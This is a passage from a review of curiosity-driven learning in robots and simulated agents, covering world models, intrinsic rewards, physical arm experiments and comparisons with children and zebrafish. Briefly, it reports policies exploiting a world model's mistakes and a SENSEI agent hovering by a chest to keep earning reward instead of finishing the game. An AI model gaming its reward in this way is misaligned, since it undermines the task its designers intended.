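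CORDIS also lists the project's deliverables, including final reports on perception, the discovery and selection of goals, instructions in ordinary language, and methods for accomplishing purposes. For food processing, the deliverables describe a simplified packing environment and the criteria for judging how well a robot picks, sorts and packs fruit and vegetables. For education, they describe changes to TIAGo and to a smaller robot called Robobo. These descriptions don't establish that a robot with self-set goals did useful work in a packing plant, a classroom or a shop.

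### Estimating progress on 25,000 goals

Language makes it easy to state far more goals than a robot can practise. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, a study partly funded by PILLAR-Robots, gave a learner 25,000 goals in a text-only world called Little-Zoo. The learner could pick things up, grow plants with water, and raise herbivores on plants and carnivores on herbivores. Eighty per cent of the goals were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water, and only 0.1 per cent, or about 25, involved carnivores.

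Training lasted 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal. That is too few to measure progress on each goal separately, so progress on one goal has to say something about similar ones. Gaven's group used a small language model to choose the learner's actions and trained a second copy of it to predict the probability of success on any goal. The program also kept older versions of this second model, so it could calculate

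progress = |predicted success now − predicted success earlier|

If the learner gets better at growing carrots, the second model also raises its prediction for other plants, including ones the learner has never tried. The program chose some goals at random and the rest in proportion to this progress. The random share fell from all of its choices to a fifth.

MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category. Choosing goals at random did not, nor did tracking progress separately for each goal. A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group that the program could easily discard. On goals not used in training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate tracking. Gaven and colleagues ran each method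 eight times. They advise against applying the findings to open-ended learning in the real world, because they used a small model in a controlled setting.

### Asking a model what looks interesting

In MAGELLAN, the language model helps to recognise similar goals, but the learner still judges which goals are worth practising by its own progress. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a model more influence. The paper points out that a robot at a desk can find endless novelty in hitting the desk at different speeds, whereas a person would try the drawer.

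SENSEI first explores with Plan2Explore to collect images. GPT-4 then looks at pairs of these images and says which is more interesting, and a smaller network learns to give each image a score that matches those choices. As the robot explores, its world model learns to predict the score, so it can judge imagined situations as well. The reward is

r = interest + β × disagreement

where disagreement again comes from an ensemble of predictors. The program keeps β small until the robot reaches a situation with a high interest score, then raises it. The robot therefore heads for the drawer first and tries out unfamiliar actions once it gets there.

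On a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding cabinet, buttons, blocks and a ball, SENSEI interacted with most objects more often than Plan2Explore or RND did, averaged over three runs. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, while RND mostly moved it around the middle of the desk, where it hit the buttons. SENSEI did about as well when GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk as when people supplied one, but the researchers had to give GPT-4 a second camera view because the arm and objects could hide one another.

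The interest score did not work well alone. In a video game where the player must find a key and open a chest, a learner rewarded only for interest carried the key to the chest and then hovered beside it. That situation had a high score, and opening the chest would have ended the game and the reward. Adding disagreement to the reward made the learner open the chest more often. In ten runs on each of two such games, a learner mastered the task sooner with world models trained with SENSEI than with those trained with Plan2Explore.

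### Borrowed interests

GPT-4 learned what looks interesting from material that people produced, so a robot that uses its scores is borrowing human interests. By the usual definition of intrinsic reward, only half of SENSEI's reward reflects the robot's own curiosity. The disagreement term depends on what the robot has learned so far, but the interest score would be the same for a robot that had learned nothing. MAGELLAN borrows less from people because it bases interest on the learner's own record of success, although people still wrote the goals.

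Sancaktar and colleagues reply that adults shape children's interests too. They cite the psychologist Karl Groos, who described "a strong drive in children to observe the activities of their elders" and to make those activities part of their play. If a child who copies a parent sweeping the floor is still curious, then outside influence alone doesn't rule out curiosity in a robot. The influence is also useful in a household robot, because its owner would rather it learned about drawers than about hitting the desk.

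The comparison with children has limits, though. A child can lose interest in the broom, or ignore the toy an adult offers and go for the keys. SENSEI's interest scores are fixed before the main exploration begins, so a picture of an open drawer gets the same score the thousandth time as the first. Sancaktar's group suggests querying GPT-4 again after each round of exploration, which would help match the scores to what the robot can do by then. But the scores would still be based only on what a picture shows. A closed box with a loose weight inside looks the same as an empty one, so the interest score would give the robot no reason to pick up the box and shake it.

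## What robot arms have learned through curiosity

Simulated arms that were rewarded only for curiosity have learned to pick up blocks and throw them. The forward models they trained along the way were good enough to be used later for planning how to stack the blocks. There is less evidence from physical robots. On most of them, the actions have come from a random number generator, a person or, most recently, a language model that proposes tasks, and curiosity has played little or no part.

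### Five toys and a teacher

One early experiment did use curiosity on a physical robot. In *Object learning through active exploration*, Ivaldi, Nguyen and colleagues describe how an iCub learned to recognise a grey dog, a ball, a red bear, a yellow car and a patchwork of coloured cubes. At each turn, the program chose a toy, then decided whether to push it, lift and drop it, or ask a person to show or move it. Engineers had programmed the movements, so the robot had to learn only what the toys looked like and which action was worth taking. Its reward was competence progress, calculated with a formula much like Baranes and Oudeyer's, divided by the cost of the action.

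The toys differed in how much there was to learn about them. In a separate test, the robot pushed each of 14 objects 30 times. A push changed the bear's appearance less than 5 per cent of the time, but the cubes' appearance more than 60 per cent of the time. The curious robot spent just over half its time on the cubes and stopped asking for the bear once it could recognise it. After a session of 60 to 90 minutes, it recognised 57 of 64 test images, while a robot that chose toys and actions at random recognised 50.

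Ivaldi and colleagues also tried an unhelpful teacher, who always showed the same side of a toy. The robot then lifted and dropped the toys itself in 41 per cent of its turns, compared with 24 per cent when the teacher was helpful. This response is sensible, but the team reports only one run for each combination of teacher and strategy, so chance could explain part of the difference, as it could for the seven extra images.

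### A hundred thousand pokes

A few years later, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Poke by Poking*, collected far more experience without using curiosity. Their physical Baxter robot poked 16 objects on a table more than 100,000 times in over 400 hours. The program picked the point, direction and length of each poke at random, and stored one image from before the poke and one from after.

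Most random pokes would have hit nothing, so the program used a depth camera to choose points on an object. The engineers had built in the attraction to objects that a curious robot is supposed to develop for itself.

The team trained an inverse model to infer the poke from the two images, together with a forward model that predicted the encoding of the second image. To test the robot, a person gave it an image of the goal. The inverse model inferred a poke that should bring the object closer to the goal, the robot made that poke, and the process repeated up to ten times. The robot moved objects, including a red cup with an unfamiliar shape, much further than any single poke had in training. But because it planned only one poke at a time, it couldn't get an object around an obstacle and pushed the obstacle along as well.

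The forward model only helped to train the encoder and never chose a poke. In a separate simulation, predicting the effects of actions reduced the amount of data the learner needed. It brought the object closer to its goal when the learner had 10,000 or 20,000 examples, but made little difference with 100,000. Agrawal also worked on ICM, which added a curiosity reward to the same pair of models a year later.

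### Stacking blocks after free play

The best evidence that curiosity can teach an arm to handle objects comes from simulation. In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022), a simulated seven-joint arm played with cubes. Its only reward was the disagreement among several forward models, the same kind of reward Plan2Explore uses.

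Each forward model was a graph neural network. One small network calculates how one object affects another, and the program uses it for every pair of objects. This means that what the model learns when one cube hits another applies to all the other pairs, and that the model still works if somebody adds a cube.

Before each action, the program searched for the action sequence on which its models' predictions disagreed most, so it didn't need to train an exploration policy. Once the models agreed about pushing, the next search could select lifting immediately, whereas a trained policy has to keep adjusting as its reward shrinks.

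In simulated time, the arm was repeatedly moving a cube after about 11 minutes and picking cubes up after about 40. After little more than an hour, it often threw them and flipped them over. Arms that used ICM, RND or the disagreement of ordinary networks to train a policy still rarely touched a cube after more than six hours. A version that kept the search but replaced the graph networks with ordinary ones eventually played in similar ways but took much longer. The search therefore seems to explain much of the advantage over ICM and RND, and the graph networks explain why the arm learned to play so quickly.

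After about six and a half hours of play, Sancaktar and colleagues stopped all training and gave the program tasks. It stacked cubes, threw them, flipped them and moved them to set places, using the same search but with a task reward instead of disagreement. In a simpler simulated world, where a ball pushes objects around a floor, the program with graph networks brought 70 per cent of the objects to a target after 100 rounds of training, compared with 8 per cent with ordinary networks. After 250 rounds, the figures were 91 and 90 per cent.

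The team also tested whether the recordings of play were useful without the model, by giving each method's recordings to a standard algorithm that learns a policy from stored data. The arm put a cube in the right place in 43 per cent of trials with recordings from the graph networks, 18 per cent with those from the ordinary networks and 7 per cent with those from ICM or RND. None of the recordings was enough for tasks with several cubes.

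These results show that a model trained entirely by curiosity can support tasks nobody had planned for. The model needed no training on each task, but people still had to write a reward function for each one. The search looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and the team says that throwing and multi-stage tasks need long plans or carefully designed rewards. The program was also given the exact position, orientation and speed of every cube, which a physical robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

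*Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) deals with the rarity of contact in another way, by giving extra weight in a simulated robot's reward to uncertainty about what it will feel. Free movement produces no touch readings worth predicting, so the robot seeks out objects. It learned to grasp them without task rewards or demonstrations, and recordings of its exploration were then enough to train policies for picking objects up and putting them down, with no further practice. An engineer still has to decide that touch matters more than sight, but this specifies much less about the task than a reward for grasping would.

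### Learning to see by moving

DySCOVER, a system Zarifis and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses curiosity to improve a robot's vision. It runs on a simulated UR10e arm with a human-like hand, and its only sensor is a fixed camera. The scene contains no objects at first, so only the robot's own body changes in the image.

The system has three parts, and all of them keep learning throughout the run. An autoencoder compresses each image into a latent state and reconstructs the image from it. Its decoder sees nothing but the latent state, so anything the encoder leaves out is missing from the reconstruction. A recurrent world model predicts the next latent state from the current one, the action and its memory of earlier steps. The third part is the policy, which trains on intrinsic reward alone:

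r = α × (reconstruction error) + β × (prediction error)

The first term rewards images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and the second rewards movements whose results the world model predicts badly. The numbers α and β set the balance between them.

As described earlier, raw prediction error favours large movements. To correct for this, another small network learns what error, b, the world model usually makes for a given state, action and memory. It trains on stored experience from earlier cycles. With e as the actual error, and leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithms finite, the second term becomes

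max(0, log e − log b)

Suppose a wide swing of the arm usually gives an error of 2 and gives 2 again this time. Its raw reward is 2, but its corrected reward is log(2/2), or zero. If a small turn of the wrist usually gives an error of 0.2 and this time gives 0.6, its raw reward is 0.6, but its corrected reward is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. The corrected reward therefore favors repeating the turn of the wrist.

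Zarifis and colleagues ran each version for 10 million simulated steps, then measured how well its autoencoder reconstructed 3,000 images of the robot in random positions.

| What chose the actions | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Random action | 4.08 |
| Reconstruction error only | 3.24 |
| Prediction error only | 3.12 |
| Both, with raw prediction error | 3.02 |
| Both, with the corrected reward | 2.77 |

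The corrected reward cut the error by 14.5 per cent compared with visual novelty alone. It took only about 4 million steps to reach the level that visual novelty reached after 10 million. Over three runs, the results typically varied by about 4 per cent for the full system and 2 per cent for visual novelty, so the 14.5 per cent difference is probably real. The 3.7 per cent difference between the second and third rows of the table is too small to be sure of. All the errors are small in absolute terms. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the typical error per pixel is about 0.020 after random action and 0.017 with the full system.

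The advantage persisted when the team cut the store of past images from 200,000 to 16,000, and it was 9.5 per cent on a simulated Franka arm. The team then added objects to the scene and trained for another million steps. Compared with visual novelty alone, error was 17 per cent lower on the parts of the image that showed objects and 24 per cent lower on the parts that showed the robot. The arm also moved objects more than 5 cm about 5.5 times per 4,000-step cycle instead of 4.6, though it still spent most of its time touching nothing.

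The correction resembles the error model in LPM, but LPM rewards errors that are lower than expected, as a sign of learning, whereas DySCOVER rewards errors that are higher. DySCOVER may therefore still reward noise. If an outcome gives errors of 1 and 7 with equal probability and the network expects 4, the reward is log(7/4), or 0.56, half the time and zero otherwise. The average reward is 0.28, and it does not decline over time. Zarifis's group did not test the system with a noisy television or anything similar.

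They also did not use a physical robot or measure success at any task. A sharper reconstruction of a cup does not mean that an arm can pick it up, and they leave tests in planning and manipulation to future work. They do not report whether the policy made the world model itself more accurate, although that is the usual aim of curiosity.

DySCOVER's closest predecessor is *Push, See, Predict*, a 2025 paper by Konstantaropoulos, Khamassi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DySCOVER. As Zarifis and colleagues describe it, the earlier system also used prediction error to collect experience that improved visual reconstruction, but it worked in separate stages. It first divided each image into a fixed number of objects. A graph-based world model then predicted the objects' behaviour, and the robot chose among pushes that engineers had defined. DySCOVER needs neither the division into objects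 nor the predefined pushes. *Push, See, Predict* mainly compared curiosity with random or rule-based action, while Zarifis's group tested DySCOVER against a stronger baseline, a policy already driven by curiosity about images. They didn't run the earlier system, so their results don't show which of the two learns faster around objects.

Other evidence also suggests that two kinds of novelty work better than one. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same model-based learner. The reward that best prepared the learner for new visual tasks combined novelty within the current episode with novelty relative to everything the learner had ever seen.

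### Thirty hours of play on a physical arm

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most substantial recent result from a physical arm. The arm played for 30 hours in total with three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy bear, two blocks, and a towel. It could run unsupervised for up to eight hours, including overnight.

A vision-language model is given the camera image and proposes a task, such as pushing an object forward or stacking it. A vision-language-action model then controls the arm as it attempts the task. Vision-language-action models often behave differently when the wording of an instruction changes slightly, which is normally a fault. Yin and colleagues use this sensitivity by having the first model vary its verbs and descriptions, so that the arm grasps, misses, slips and collides in many different ways. They then use the recordings to train a world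 model that generates video from the robot's actions.

To measure the benefit, the team compared generated video with more than 500 real clips. The table shows how much the two differed on a standard measure of visual similarity, where a lower score means a closer match.

| Training data | Successful grasp | Missed grasp | Slip | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
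| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

When each training set held six hours of data, robot play barely improved the prediction of successful grasps but clearly improved the prediction of failures. This is consistent with the idea that world models predict false successes because their training data contain so few failures. The team also trained a version first on frames resembling successful demonstrations and later on less similar ones, which lowered the figure for collisions to 0.072.

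The model was also useful for judging and improving policies. Yin and colleagues ran 18 policies 20 times each on the physical arm and 50 times each in the world model, and the two sets of success rates correlated at 0.88. They then took policies that had learned from fewer than ten demonstrations and trained them further by reinforcement learning inside the world model. On the physical arm, success rose by up to 65 per cent. Inside a model trained on demonstrations, the same procedure helped less and sometimes made the policies worse, because they learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

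PlayWorld supports the idea that play makes better world models, but it provides little evidence about curiosity, because the arm received no intrinsic reward and the proposed tasks did not depend on what the world model had yet to learn. The paper presents the absence of a reward as an advantage, since nobody has to design one. It also acknowledges that much of the play was repetitive, and suggests directing future play towards uncertain or rare interactions, which is what an intrinsic reward is meant to do. Giving the same arm another 30 hours with tasks chosen by disagreement would test whether curiosity adds anything.

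Varied data alone may not be enough. A model trained on human play predicted missed grasps better than one trained on demonstrations, but it was the worst at judging policies and often produced blurry video. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because people moved the arm in ways the policies never would. A robot that seeks whatever its model predicts worst could have the same problem.

*PlayPolicy* (2026) presents another way to make a robot play without intrinsic reward. People first operate the robot remotely, handling objects with no goal in mind. A policy learns to imitate recordings of this play, then runs by itself to collect more data with little supervision. It also learns safe behaviour from the recordings instead of being explicitly programmed for it. The robot therefore starts with human habits of play, and its own learning progress doesn't affect what it tries.

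### What physical experience costs

A simulator can run ten arms at once and reset every cube instantly, but a physical arm has to finish each movement before it starts the next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of QT-Opt, in which seven arms learned to grasp with a reward for success. The survey's figures for QT-Opt allow a rough comparison with the earlier robots.

| Robot | Time | Actions | Time per action |
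|---|---|---|---|
| iCub, pushing 14 objects | 6–7 hours | 420 pushes | about 1 minute |
| Baxter, poking | over 400 hours | over 100,000 pokes | about 14 seconds |
| QT-Opt, seven arms | about 800 robot-hours | over 580,000 grasps | about 5 seconds |

The DySCOVER experiment used 10 million steps, which would keep one physical arm moving for nearly twelve days at ten actions per second, and its arm had nothing to pick up. The free play with cubes seems much more practical at six and a half hours, and Sancaktar and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to using their method on a real robot. But that time was split into nearly 6,000 episodes of about four seconds each. If every episode starts with the cubes back in place, as is normal in such simulators, and a person needs ten seconds to rearrange them, the resets alone would take about 16 hours.

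Researchers have found ways to avoid most resets. The walls of a wooden arena kept the Baxter's objects from falling off. In *PlayWorld*, the vision-language model detects objects drifting out of reach and directs the arm to bring them back, though people still check on the robot occasionally and tidy the scene. In the free-play simulation, the team replaced the table with a large plane so that cubes could not fall, but the arm could still throw them out of reach.

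Each of these solutions limits what the robot can learn. A model trained on a block inside walls never learns what happens at the edge of a table. An arm that has to restore the scene by itself can practise folding a towel but not cracking an egg, because it can't put the egg back together. Curiosity makes this worse because it steers the arm towards the outcomes its model predicts worst, which include breakages and spills that no arm can undo.

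*Physical AI* concludes that robots can collect data on their own at scale only when resets and outcome labelling are both reliable. Training a forward model doesn't require outcome labels, but it still requires resets.

Sensor noise hides small improvements. If the camera's estimate of the block's position is typically off by 0.5 cm, the noise adds 0.25 to the squared error on average, more than the 0.14 that remained by the fourth push in the earlier example. The simulated cubes had no such noise, but a physical robot needs extra pushes to average it out, and each takes several seconds.

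Repeated poking can wear a robot arm's joints. If the gears loosen over a hundred thousand pokes, the same command moves the arm differently, and the forward model has to relearn how the arm moves as well as learn how objects respond. A reward for learning progress would also reward this relearning, so the robot could spend part of its limited time on movements it had already mastered.

Training in simulation avoids wear on the arm, but the robot learns the simulator's contacts and friction, which may differ from those of the real world. Yin and colleagues reduce this gap by learning the simulator itself from recordings of the physical arm during play. Their world model still makes mistakes, especially over long sequences or when a policy controls the arm differently than during play, and they have tested it only in a controlled laboratory. Training it on the play data took two days on eight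 Nvidia H200 processors.

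## Whether curious machines develop as children and animals do

Researchers compare what curious robots and children learn, the order in which they learn it, and the mistakes they make along the way. The most detailed recent comparison comes from Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) taught simulated robots to carry out commands and gave some of them an extra reward for curiosity. *Science Advances* published the study in July 2026.

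The robot resembles a truck crane, with two wheels and an arm with two joints. Its camera produces an image of 16 by 16 pixels, each with a colour and a distance. It also has 16 touch sensors and senses the position of its arm. A command consists of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes give 180 possible commands. The robot trained on 60 of them, and the team used the other 120 to test whether it could understand new combinations of familiar words.

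Each attempt starts with two objects in the arena, the one named in the command and another chosen at random. The robot has 30 steps to carry out the command and receives an extrinsic reward if it succeeds. It also hears two voices, each a sequence of coded words. The command voice repeats the command at every step. The feedback voice names any possible goal the robot achieves, even if it wasn't the one commanded. For example, a robot told to watch the red pillar might bump into a blue cone and hear "push forward blue cone".

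### One quantity that two learners fight over

The design comes from Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory in which brains work to keep their percepts from surprising them. The robot's forward model has a latent state, z, and holds two beliefs about it at each step. The prior, p(z), is what the model expects before the new percept arrives, and the posterior, q(z), is what it believes afterwards. Training adjusts the forward model to reduce

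F = KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] − E[log p(o′)]

Here the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, shows how far the percept changed the belief, and o′ is the next percept. The second term is a measure of accuracy, so a model that predicts the next percept well has a lower F. The policy learns to reduce a different quantity:

G = −η KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] − r − α H

where r is the extrinsic reward, H is the randomness of the robot's movements, and η and α are weights. The divergence now has a minus sign. The policy therefore earns reward for finding percepts that change the model's beliefs, while the model trains to make those changes smaller.

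Suppose the arm hits a pole when the model did not predict contact. If the model's beliefs before and after contact are both normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and contact moves the average from 0 to 2, the divergence is 2² / 2 = 2. After some practice, the model predicts 1.5 before contact, and the same swing gives a divergence of 0.5² / 2 = 0.125. The team set η separately for each sense: 1 for touch and for the arm's position, 0.3 for the feedback voice and 0.03 for vision. The first swing would give a reward of 2, whereas an equally large change in a belief about the image would give 0.06.

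The formula is closer to information gain than to giving the robot points for wrong predictions, which is how Herald Business, a newspaper that covered the study, describes it. VIME and similar systems, like the earlier program on which the Okinawa team built, measure what the robot learns about its model's parameters. Tinker and his colleagues replaced the parameters with the latent state, so their robot earns reward for learning what is happening now, even if it learns nothing lasting.

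Whether noise can trap such a robot depends on the kind of noise. Storing a frame of static in the latent state raises the divergence without helping to predict the next frame, so training should teach the model to ignore static. But once a tossed coin has landed, the next image will show the same side, so storing which side is up helps the model predict that image. Each toss would then change the model's beliefs and earn a reward, however many tosses the robot had already seen. The group studied noisy observations in an earlier simulation, but the crane experiments did not include a distraction of this kind.

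### Twice as fast

Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots for 60,000 attempts at each of three levels of curiosity. At the highest level, which included curiosity about the feedback voice, the robots carried out 85.1 per cent of the commands they had not been trained on. Robots without curiosity carried out 41 per cent, and the result for robots curious only about sight, touch and the position of the arm fell between the two.

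The team then gave the robots without curiosity another 60,000 attempts, and they reached 80.8 per cent. Curiosity about halved the training time, but the robots could learn to combine words without it. All the robots received a task reward, so the experiment does not show what curiosity would achieve without one.

The forward model may have mattered more than the curiosity. A standard reinforcement-learning program with a memory but no forward model almost never succeeded when it trained on all six verbs. When it trained on only "watch", "be near" and "push forward", it succeeded about 59 per cent of the time. The team tried many settings for this program and reports the best results, but the program had fewer parameters than the team's own model (2.9 million instead of 4 million). Tinker and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that their design is better than other AI models.

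In a test of what the forward model had learned, a robot looked at the arena once and then received its own predictions in place of further percepts. Its command was to touch the top of the yellow pillar. When fully trained, the robot predicted what it would see well enough to complete the task blind. Halfway through training, the same robot had wandered off and predicted seeing an object that wasn't there.

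The feedback voice complicates the result in two ways. First, it speaks only when the robot achieves one of the engineers' goals, so a robot that is curious about the voice earns reward for achieving goals it did not expect to achieve. This directs the robot towards the engineers' tasks in a way that curiosity about its own percepts alone would not. Second, because the second object in the arena could have any colour and shape, a robot may have achieved some of the held-back goals by accident and heard some of the 120 held-back sentences as feedback. Those sentences would then have been new to it only as commands.

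### How many words it takes

The team repeated the experiment with smaller vocabularies, always training on a third of the commands. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes (48 commands), success on the untrained commands fell to 29 per cent in the paper's results. The paper's discussion rounds this to "near 25%", and OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* also gives 25 per cent.

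The robots with the small vocabulary did just as well as the others on the commands they had trained on, so the actions were not too hard for them. They had less reason to learn what each word meant separately. With 16 training commands, each colour appears in about four, and a robot can memorise all 16. With 60, each colour appears in about ten, alongside many different verbs and shapes, and learning a separate meaning for each word becomes simpler than memorising every command. The latent states of the fully trained robots fit this explanation: the verbs formed the same pattern for every colour, whereas halfway through training the pattern was still partly broken.

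Tinker and colleagues relate this to an old puzzle about children, who learn to understand far more sentences than they hear. They suggest that the number of examples a learner needs might grow with the number of words (6 + 6 + 5 = 17) instead of the number of possible commands (6 × 6 × 5 = 180), and say the new results make this more plausible. But the robots were always trained on a third of the possible commands, so the experiment could not show which of the two determines how many examples are needed. A direct test would add words and increase the training set only in proportion to the number of words.

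### Order of learning, play and a dip

The robots succeeded first on commands they had trained on and only later on new combinations. The team compares this with Michael Tomasello's finding that young children use each verb in its own fixed phrases before they generalise. The resemblance is weak, because almost any program that learns from examples at first does better on those examples than on new ones.

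The team also predicted that simple actions would develop before complex ones, but the results only partly supported this. The robot learned to push an object left or right later than it learned the other four actions, but those four ("watch", "be near", "push forward" and "touch the top") developed at about the same speed. The side pushes probably came later partly because of the rules for success. A push to the side had to move the object twice as far as a push forward, and the robot had to do it with its arm while its wheels were turning slowly.

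Halfway through training, the curious robots often ignored the command and knocked things over. None of the tasks called for this play, as Tinker pointed out in OIST's announcement. But the robots earned reward for unexpected touches and random movement, and hitting things is a good way to get both. The evidence for this phase is example videos, and the paper doesn't report how often it happened or how it differed between the curious robots and the others.

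The most striking resemblance is in how children and the robot learn exceptions to a rule. Children often say "went" correctly at first, switch to "goed" once they have picked up the rule for the past tense, and later return to "went", so a graph of their success over time looks like a U. To create an exception for the robot, the team swapped the rewards for two commands. After "watch magenta pillar", the robot got its reward for being near the green pole, and after "be near green pole", it got its reward for watching the magenta pillar.

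In nine of ten robots, success on these two commands rose early, fell, then recovered to a higher level than before. When the same commands had their normal meanings, success rose steadily in all ten robots. By the end of training, the robots succeeded on 83 per cent of trained commands, 74 per cent of untrained ones and 51 per cent of the exceptions, where individual robots ranged from 5 to 90 per cent.

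The dip does not seem to be an accident of scoring. The team's program smoothed each robot's curve and looked for a fall followed by a rise. It counted dips as small as 3 per cent of the robot's own range, but it applied the same standard to the robots trained without exceptions, and the difference between the groups was far larger than chance would explain. One robot's latent states also changed as the theory predicts. Halfway through training, the network wrongly grouped "watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" commands. By the end, it grouped the command with the "be near" commands.

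This is good evidence that the network over-applied a rule and then corrected itself. It doesn't show that curiosity played a part, because the paper compared robots with and without exceptions and reports no robots that faced the exceptions without curiosity.

"The robots are not thinking like children," Tani said in OIST's announcement, and he described their situation as very abstract compared with a child's. A baby spends months moving, looking and being with people before it says much, and then usually begins with single words. The crane started with three-word commands and no experience. It needed 60,000 attempts, or up to 1.8 million steps. A physical robot taking one step per second would need about three weeks to complete 1.8 million steps.

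### Children, adults and programs in one game

A more direct way to compare machines with people is to put both in the same world. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) used Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft. The player walks around a grid, collects wood and stone, builds tools, eats, drinks and fights. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood before a table and a table before a pickaxe. When the character dies, the game starts again on a new map.

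The team recruited 51 children at a museum and 24 adults at a university. The game was too hard for the youngest, so the analysis covers 26 children aged 8 and over. Participants watched a short video about the buttons and then played for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them the aim, and the screen showed no score.

Three kinds of learning program played the same game for a million steps each, with 13 runs per kind. NovelD earned rewards for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar situations, using RND to measure novelty. APT earned them for reaching a wide variety of states. The third earned extrinsic rewards for achievements and for staying healthy. A player that pressed buttons at random was the baseline.

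Adults explored best, beating both intrinsically motivated programs on all five of the team's scores, which covered achievements and the share of the map visited. The program with the extrinsic reward beat those two programs on most scores and matched adults on the average number of achievements per game. But the programs needed more than a hundred times as many steps as people to reach similar results. The people had an advantage because 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played Minecraft before.

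Lidayan and colleagues then asked which intrinsic reward best described what the players did. They calculated three quantities from each player's recorded game.

Entropy measures how varied the player's states were:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. A player who divides the time equally among four states scores 2 bits, and one who spends nearly all of it in a single state scores close to 0.

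The team measured information gain by counting how often a player tried each action in each state. After N tries of action a in state s, the information gained so far is log(1 + N). With natural logarithms, the first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth about 0.10. The score for each game is the average amount added per action.

The team calculated empowerment, the influence of a player's actions over what follows, from the results the player had seen. They treated the outcome of an untried action as completely unpredictable, so players got credit only for control they had experienced. The team added up the values for all the states.

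Among both adults and children, people who unlocked more achievements had higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain was not related to achievements. Over time, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan's group suggests that a learning program might benefit from seeking variety first and control later.

### What the correlations can bear

The correlations have a simpler explanation. To keep the number of states manageable, the team defined a state by what the player was facing, what they were carrying, and any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. Making a pickaxe therefore puts a player in a new state. More achievements bring more states, which tends to raise entropy, and each new state's empowerment is added to the total. Players who wanted only better tools could have produced both correlations. Empowerment also rose steadily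 over time partly because it was summed over more and more states.

The result for information gain is just as hard to interpret, because the count goes up whenever a player tries something new, whether or not anything happens. A player who presses every button in front of every tree would score well and learn little, as the team points out. A measure of how much the player's beliefs changed might give a different answer, but a recording of button presses doesn't show what a child believes. The study didn't measure learning progress.

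The finding also changed between versions. The abstract of a 2023 workshop version, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported that human exploration correlated significantly with information gain. The 2025 paper does not explain the change. It isn't surprising with 26 children and 24 adults, and measures that depend on how the researchers define a state, but it is a reason not to conclude much from the missing correlation.

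The programs' own scores are more informative, because their rewards are known. APT was rewarded for variety, yet it had lower entropy than the program rewarded for achievements. A researcher who had only the recordings and used entropy to guess which program was rewarded for variety would have chosen the wrong one, and could make the same mistake about what motivates a child.

The team also analysed what players said to themselves. Children talked about twice as much as adults, at 16 words a minute, and 21 per cent of their remarks expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!". Children who stated goals more often also unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8, whereas asking questions showed no such correlation. This would fit the view that people explore by setting themselves goals. However, the sample was only ten children, a language model sorted the remarks, and Lidayan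 and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Children who already knew what to do may simply have had more goals to talk about.

### A simulated fish that gives up

Animals allow a closer comparison than children, because researchers can record much of the brain while the animal behaves. Larval zebrafish are small and transparent enough for a microscope to follow activity across nearly the whole brain. In an experiment that Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues published in 2019, fish were placed in a virtual world that normally moved as they swam. When the experimenters stopped the surroundings from responding, the fish swam harder for a while, then gave up and stayed still before trying again. Glia, brain cells that are not neurons, appeared to track the number of failed attempts.

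Reece Keller, Aran Nayebi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated fish to reproduce this behaviour from an intrinsic reward called 3M-Progress. The fish has two world models. It learns the first in its normal surroundings, and that model then stays fixed as a kind of memory of how the world should work. The second keeps learning, and the reward depends on how far the two diverge.

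Under the rewards described earlier, for surprise or for learning progress, a fish would soon learn that swimming has no effect, and its reward would fade. The fixed model addresses this weakness because the remembered world does not adapt, so the fish still has something to compare its new situation with. Keller's group reports that the simulated fish switched between effort and passivity much as real ones do, and that activity in its network predicted the recorded activity of neurons and glia. The group had not trained the network on recordings of behaviour or brains.

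This is a harder test than matching a learning curve, because the network has to match thousands of cells as well as the behaviour, but a good match could still have other explanations. Researchers usually fit a mapping from the network's units to the recorded cells, and networks that work quite differently can do well if the mapping is flexible enough. Any network that switches between two modes at the right moments will also predict the many cells whose activity follows the switch. The behaviour tested, a fish stopping swimming when it gets nowhere, is also much narrower than an infant's play.

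Extending such work to more complicated worlds has proved difficult. An attempt to use richer environments in a Carnegie Mellon thesis stalled because the agents first had to learn those environments reliably. Comparing agents with animals makes little sense until the agents can do this.

### Stages that nobody programmed

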